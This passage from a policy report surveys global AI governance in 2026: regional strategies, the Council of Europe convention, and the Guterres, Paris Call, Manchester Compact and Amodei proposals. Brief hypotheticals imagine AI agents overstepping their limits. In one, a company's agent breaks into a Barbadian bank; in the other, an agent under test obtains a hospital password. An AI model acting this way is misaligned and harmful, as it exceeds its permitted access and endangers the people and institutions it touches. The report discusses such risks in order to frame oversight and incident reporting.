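| ASEAN, 11 members | Nothing specific to AI. A planned digital agreement would bind its parties | Mainly national programmes and private data centres | No detailed joint request, but members want help with capacity |
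| Latin America and the Caribbean | No common AI law | National plans, above all Brazil's, and some joint research | Investment in capacity and, in the Caribbean, shared compute |

African ministers endorsed the African Union's Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It encourages governments to write national strategies, build infrastructure and data sets, train people and protect them from harm. The strategy is not legally binding, but it gives countries that were mostly absent from earlier AI initiatives a common position they wrote themselves.

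The African Union's best route to something like the Brussels effect is trade. Its members adopted a protocol on digital trade in February 2024 as part of the African free trade area. Once enough countries ratify the protocol, it will bind those that have. With a combined market of about 1.5 billion people, they could bargain with foreign suppliers over prices or where the suppliers store data. But many of those people cannot yet afford paid AI services, so a developer would lose less revenue by leaving Africa than by leaving Europe. African governments also bargain separately. Thirteen of them had signed China's WAICO agreement by the end of July.

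ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024, addressed mainly to companies. A bank in Manila can use it to decide when a person should check an automated loan decision, but the bank faces no penalty for ignoring it. A voluntary guide suits ASEAN because it works by consensus and its members range from Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, to Laos and Myanmar. Members that want binding rules pass their own, as Vietnam did in December 2025.

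The planned Digital Economy Framework Agreement would go further, with common rules on digital trade and the movement of data between countries. Chatham House, which still called it "proposed" in August 2026, regards it as a possible basis for standards that others could adopt. The agreement would make it easier for a Vietnamese start-up to sell software in Thailand, but would do little to change who owns the chips. Malaysia and Singapore already host large data centres, where foreign companies own much of the equipment. ASEAN's members also have different partners. Singapore helped to found Pax Silica, while Brunei and Vietnam joined WAICO.

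Latin American governments agreed on the Santiago Declaration, a non-binding statement of ethical principles, in 2023. Their most practical joint effort is Latam-GPT, an open model built by institutions across the region and led by a Chilean research centre. The developers adapted Meta's Llama using local texts so that the model better reflects Latin American history, laws and speech. This is much cheaper than training a frontier model, and the region keeps its own copy. But the project still started from an American company's model, which shows the limits of cooperation without much compute.

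Brazil has the largest budget in the region, with a national plan worth about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) over several years. This is more than the UN wants for its whole Global Fund, but most of it is for Brazil itself. Politics makes a common regional position difficult, since Brazil joined WAICO within a few weeks of five other Latin American countries joining Pax Silica. The main joint proposal in the Caribbean is for the regional compute pools discussed in Bridgetown.

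The UN is useful to all three regions partly because their own organisations have little money. With more money from its members, a regional body could do some things better than the UN, such as buying cloud services jointly or testing models in shared languages.

### Two agreements among smaller groups

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. Through the process's reporting framework, the OECD asks developers to describe how they find and reduce risks, and publishes their answers. Companies take part voluntarily, and nobody checks their reports against the models. A government without its own testers can use the reports to compare what developers promise, but not to find out which promises they kept.

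The G7 and the EU lead the process, with support from a wider group of countries that does not include China or most African countries. The G7's own interest may be fading. Tanner and colleagues report that officials updated the framework in May 2026, but that the G7 leaders' texts from their June summit did not mention it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written a binding convention on AI. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it on the first day. Countries that ratify it must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, though national security is exempt. The rules are firmest for public authorities. For private companies, each country can apply the convention's obligations directly or choose other measures. The American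 signature therefore places no duty on OpenAI unless the United States ratifies the convention and decides how to apply it to companies.

Eleven countries from outside the Council helped draft the convention, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Japan, Mexico and the United States. None was African, and neither China nor India took part. Other countries can join once the convention is in force, but only by invitation and with the unanimous consent of its parties.

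## The calls for a global AI framework in November 2026

No AI law applies worldwide. In November 2026, three politicians and the head of an AI company each proposed ways to control the most advanced systems. President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered signatures for the Paris Call on 9 November, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a worldwide framework at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a plan for the G20, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals for national legislation. Only Guterres's plan would let every country take part in the drafting, and he leaves office on 31 December.

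At the General Assembly's high-level meetings in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Also in September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in AI development. The heads of NVIDIA and Meta disagreed with them, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

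### The summit in Barbados

The UN and Barbados hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The organisers expected about 150 people, but more than 250 took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service. They came from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts. Military AI was not on the agenda, and the organisers did not plan to negotiate a text.

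The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South but does not commit anyone to a particular sum. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of processors and stronger institutions for managing AI risks.

Much of the discussion was about countries that use AI but cannot check it. Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the UN's technology office, cited a World Bank count of 500 computer security response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. The day before, the Scientific Panel had published a brief on capacity-building that recommended tests in a country's own languages.

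Barbados's Prime Minister Mia Mottley spoke for small states, which she said often have no say in the rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI company should compensate a Barbadian bank if the company's agent broke into it, and that her government needed an emergency "kill switch" for the company's models. She added that the switch "has to be a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

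Barbados could write the switch into its purchase contracts without waiting for the UN. The switch would stop the models that Barbadians use, but not an attacker who runs a model abroad. It also would not help if a foreign government cut off a model that Barbados wanted to keep, as the American order on Fable 5 did in June. Compensation is harder to arrange, because although Barbados can make a company liable under its own law, the bank would need a foreign court to enforce the judgment if the company had no assets on the island.

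### What Guterres asked for

In Bridgetown, Guterres described AI as driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from governments to a few companies and people. He asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. In the same remarks he described the call from Bridgetown more modestly, as a request to "begin discussions". Governments could do that within weeks and still have no framework by November 2027.

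On 24 November he took the proposal to a Security Council debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying their risks. He said the concentration of power in a handful of countries and companies was worrisome, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carried the greatest responsibility. The speech created no obligations, and he did not ask the Council to use its binding powers on frontier AI.

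Existing bodies could do much of what he wants on a voluntary basis. Binding the developers would take much more.

| Request | Who could do it now | Legal act for a voluntary version | Legal act to bind developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common baselines | ITU and other standards bodies could draft them | An Assembly resolution endorsing them | National laws, or a treaty that states carry into national law |
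| Common methods of evaluation and verification | National AI safety institutes, through their existing network | An agreement among the institutes | National laws giving testers access to models before release |
| Sharing of incidents and near misses | The UN technology office could keep a register | An Assembly resolution assigning the task and the money | National reporting duties, with agreements on sharing confidential reports |
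| Independent oversight | Nobody worldwide. The EU's AI Office covers models on the European market | An Assembly resolution creating a body that developers could invite to test models | A treaty with inspection rights, or national regulators with power over developers |

Common methods matter because small differences in a test can change its result. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a protected computer each time it tries, and each try is independent. With ten tries, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With a hundred tries, it is about 87%. Two governments might therefore test the same model honestly, and one might call it safe while the other calls it dangerous. The safety institutes could agree on the number of tries without a new law, but they would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

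Reports of near misses are harder to collect. If an agent under test in California obtained a hospital's password and an engineer stopped it before it did any harm, a rule that covered only actual damage would not require a report, even though other developers and hospitals could learn from the incident. Aviation authorities encourage such reports partly by promising confidentiality. A UN register would probably have to do the same, since companies might otherwise fear lawsuits or embarrassment.

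Independent oversight is the least developed of the four requests. Guterres told the Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because their makers are held to account. But national regulators in those industries can ground an aircraft or ban a drug, and international nuclear inspectors work under agreements that states have accepted. Gill described the proposed AI framework as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, and said it was "not a treaty" and not regulation. Such a framework could help Barbados train testers, but it would not give them access to American laboratories. By contrast, Guterres wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

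A year is probably enough to agree on principles and perhaps an incident register. After adopting the Global Digital Compact, governments took eleven months just to settle the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue, neither of which can compel anyone. A treaty with inspectors would almost certainly take longer, and it would do little without the United States and China.

### The Paris Call

Of the four proposals, the Paris Call is the most detailed one that has signatures. It calls for a common framework for evaluating frontier models, clearer responsibility for harm, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format in a public repository. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

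The list of signatories has changed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the same day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

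The United States and China did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Google and Meta did not sign either. Five American firms hold most of the world's AI compute, and of these only Microsoft is on the published lists.

Developers have to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. The promise to be able to shut models down is firmer because it covers training and use inside the company, where some of this year's incidents began. But it applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it does not cover downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

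CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the declaration for having no deadlines, common risk limits or penalties. As a remedy, Macron suggested in his message to the Bridgetown summit that agreement to the principles be a condition for market access. The EU could do something like this by law because developers want its customers. Sierra Leone could pass the same law, but a company would lose little by staying out of its market.

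### Burnham's plan for the G20

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) starts from the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. These topics overlap heavily with Guterres's requests, so the two texts could support each other, or diplomats could have to divide their time between them.

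The G20's advantage is its membership, which includes the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, along with 17 other countries, the European Union and the African Union. African states therefore have a collective seat, but Barbados and the other small Caribbean countries do not. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so the United States or China could weaken a declaration and then ignore it.

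Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight schedule. Its headline refers to a "coalition of the willing". Britain could easily find willing partners, since many have signed the Paris Call, but a coalition without the United States and China would defeat the main purpose of using the G20.

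Burnham intends to seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids writing a law that soon needs changing, but it also leaves Britain without a legal means of enforcing the principles it asks others to accept.

Any baseline will need regular revision, because a model could pass every agreed test in 2027 and still be unsafe. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

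### Amodei's proposals for national laws

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls for legislation requiring frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he has delayed the training of Anthropic's own next model by at least six weeks.

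The waiting period is the part most relevant to concentration. The Panel pointed out in July that a company with the best unreleased model can use it to extend its lead. A compulsory wait would slow this down, but it would also give foreign competitors time to catch up. Since the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier, American legislators may hesitate to impose a wait that China does not match.

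David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that an established company was seeking rules to protect its position. Anthropic would benefit from rules it can afford and a newcomer cannot. But the blocking power and the resident evaluators would restrict Anthropic too, and a company acting alone cannot stop its competitors from continuing. Whether the law protected the leaders would depend largely on where Congress set the threshold and who paid for the tests.

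| Proposal | Who takes part | Main duties | Enforcement | Voice of countries without frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's framework | All UN members | Baselines, tests, incident reports and oversight, still to be defined | None specified | Equal part in any Assembly vote |
| Paris Call | 18 leaders of countries and 11 of AI organisations by 23 November | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, alerts and some outside testing | None | A few have signed |
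| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | Human control, disclosure and independent checks | None specified | Some members, and Africa through the African Union |
| Amodei's proposals | Countries that pass the laws, above all the United States | Risk assessments, outside tests and a waiting period | A government could block training | None in another country's legislature |

Amodei's plan would have the strongest enforcement and give other countries the least influence. A Kenyan user might be safer because of an American law, but Kenya's government could not amend it or check how officials applied it. Guterres's plan would give other countries more influence but have weaker enforcement. Congress could combine the two without a treaty by passing a law and requiring American evaluators to share their findings with foreign regulators.

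The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In September, Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, The Express Tribune reported. A law would therefore need unusual support in Congress or a change in the president's position.

### The search for a new Secretary-General

As of 4 December 2026, the UN had not chosen a successor to Guterres. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Security Council's recommendation. A candidate needs at least nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported the leaked results of the 10th straw poll, held on 30 November.

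| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Discouraging votes from permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan had enough votes but faced two possible vetoes. Nusseibeh was one vote short and faced one possible veto. A new candidate could still enter, and some diplomats think an under-secretary-general may have to act as caretaker in January. The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) also mentions a possible extension of Guterres's term.

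There is therefore no incoming policy on AI to assess, and the candidates' careers are only a weak guide to what they would do about AI companies. Grynspan leads UNCTAD, whose reports have documented that a few companies and countries dominate research spending. Grossi runs the International Atomic Energy Agency, so he knows how international inspection works and how much it depends on states' consent.

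The selection of the next Secretary-General favours cautious candidates, because the United States and China can each veto a candidate, and one who promised strong UN oversight of frontier AI would risk an American veto. The winner could be bolder once in office, although the Secretariat would still depend on members for money. Guterres said he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly is necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

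### What continues without Guterres

The Assembly has approved the Compact, the technology office, the Panel and the next Dialogue, but not Guterres's proposals for the framework and the Global Fund. The next Secretary-General could drop those proposals without a vote, or replace Gill, who has worked on most of the UN's AI projects since 2022. A caretaker Secretary-General could keep the existing bodies running but would have less authority to start something new.

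The second Dialogue, in May 2027, is the first large UN meeting where governments could discuss a draft. Its co-chair from Saint Kitts and Nevis may help keep the Caribbean proposals on the agenda. But the Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate, so the Assembly would have to start separate talks. The Assembly will review the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, and Guterres's one-year deadline falls about two months into that session.

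Any member state can propose the necessary resolution, even if the Secretary-General's post is empty. Barbados is an obvious sponsor. Norway and Finland could join it, since they have already won support from 32 states and the European Commission for their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the Bridgetown summit had heeded that call. The sponsors would need a majority of the Assembly to open talks, and they could begin with the incident register, which requires the least from the United States and China.
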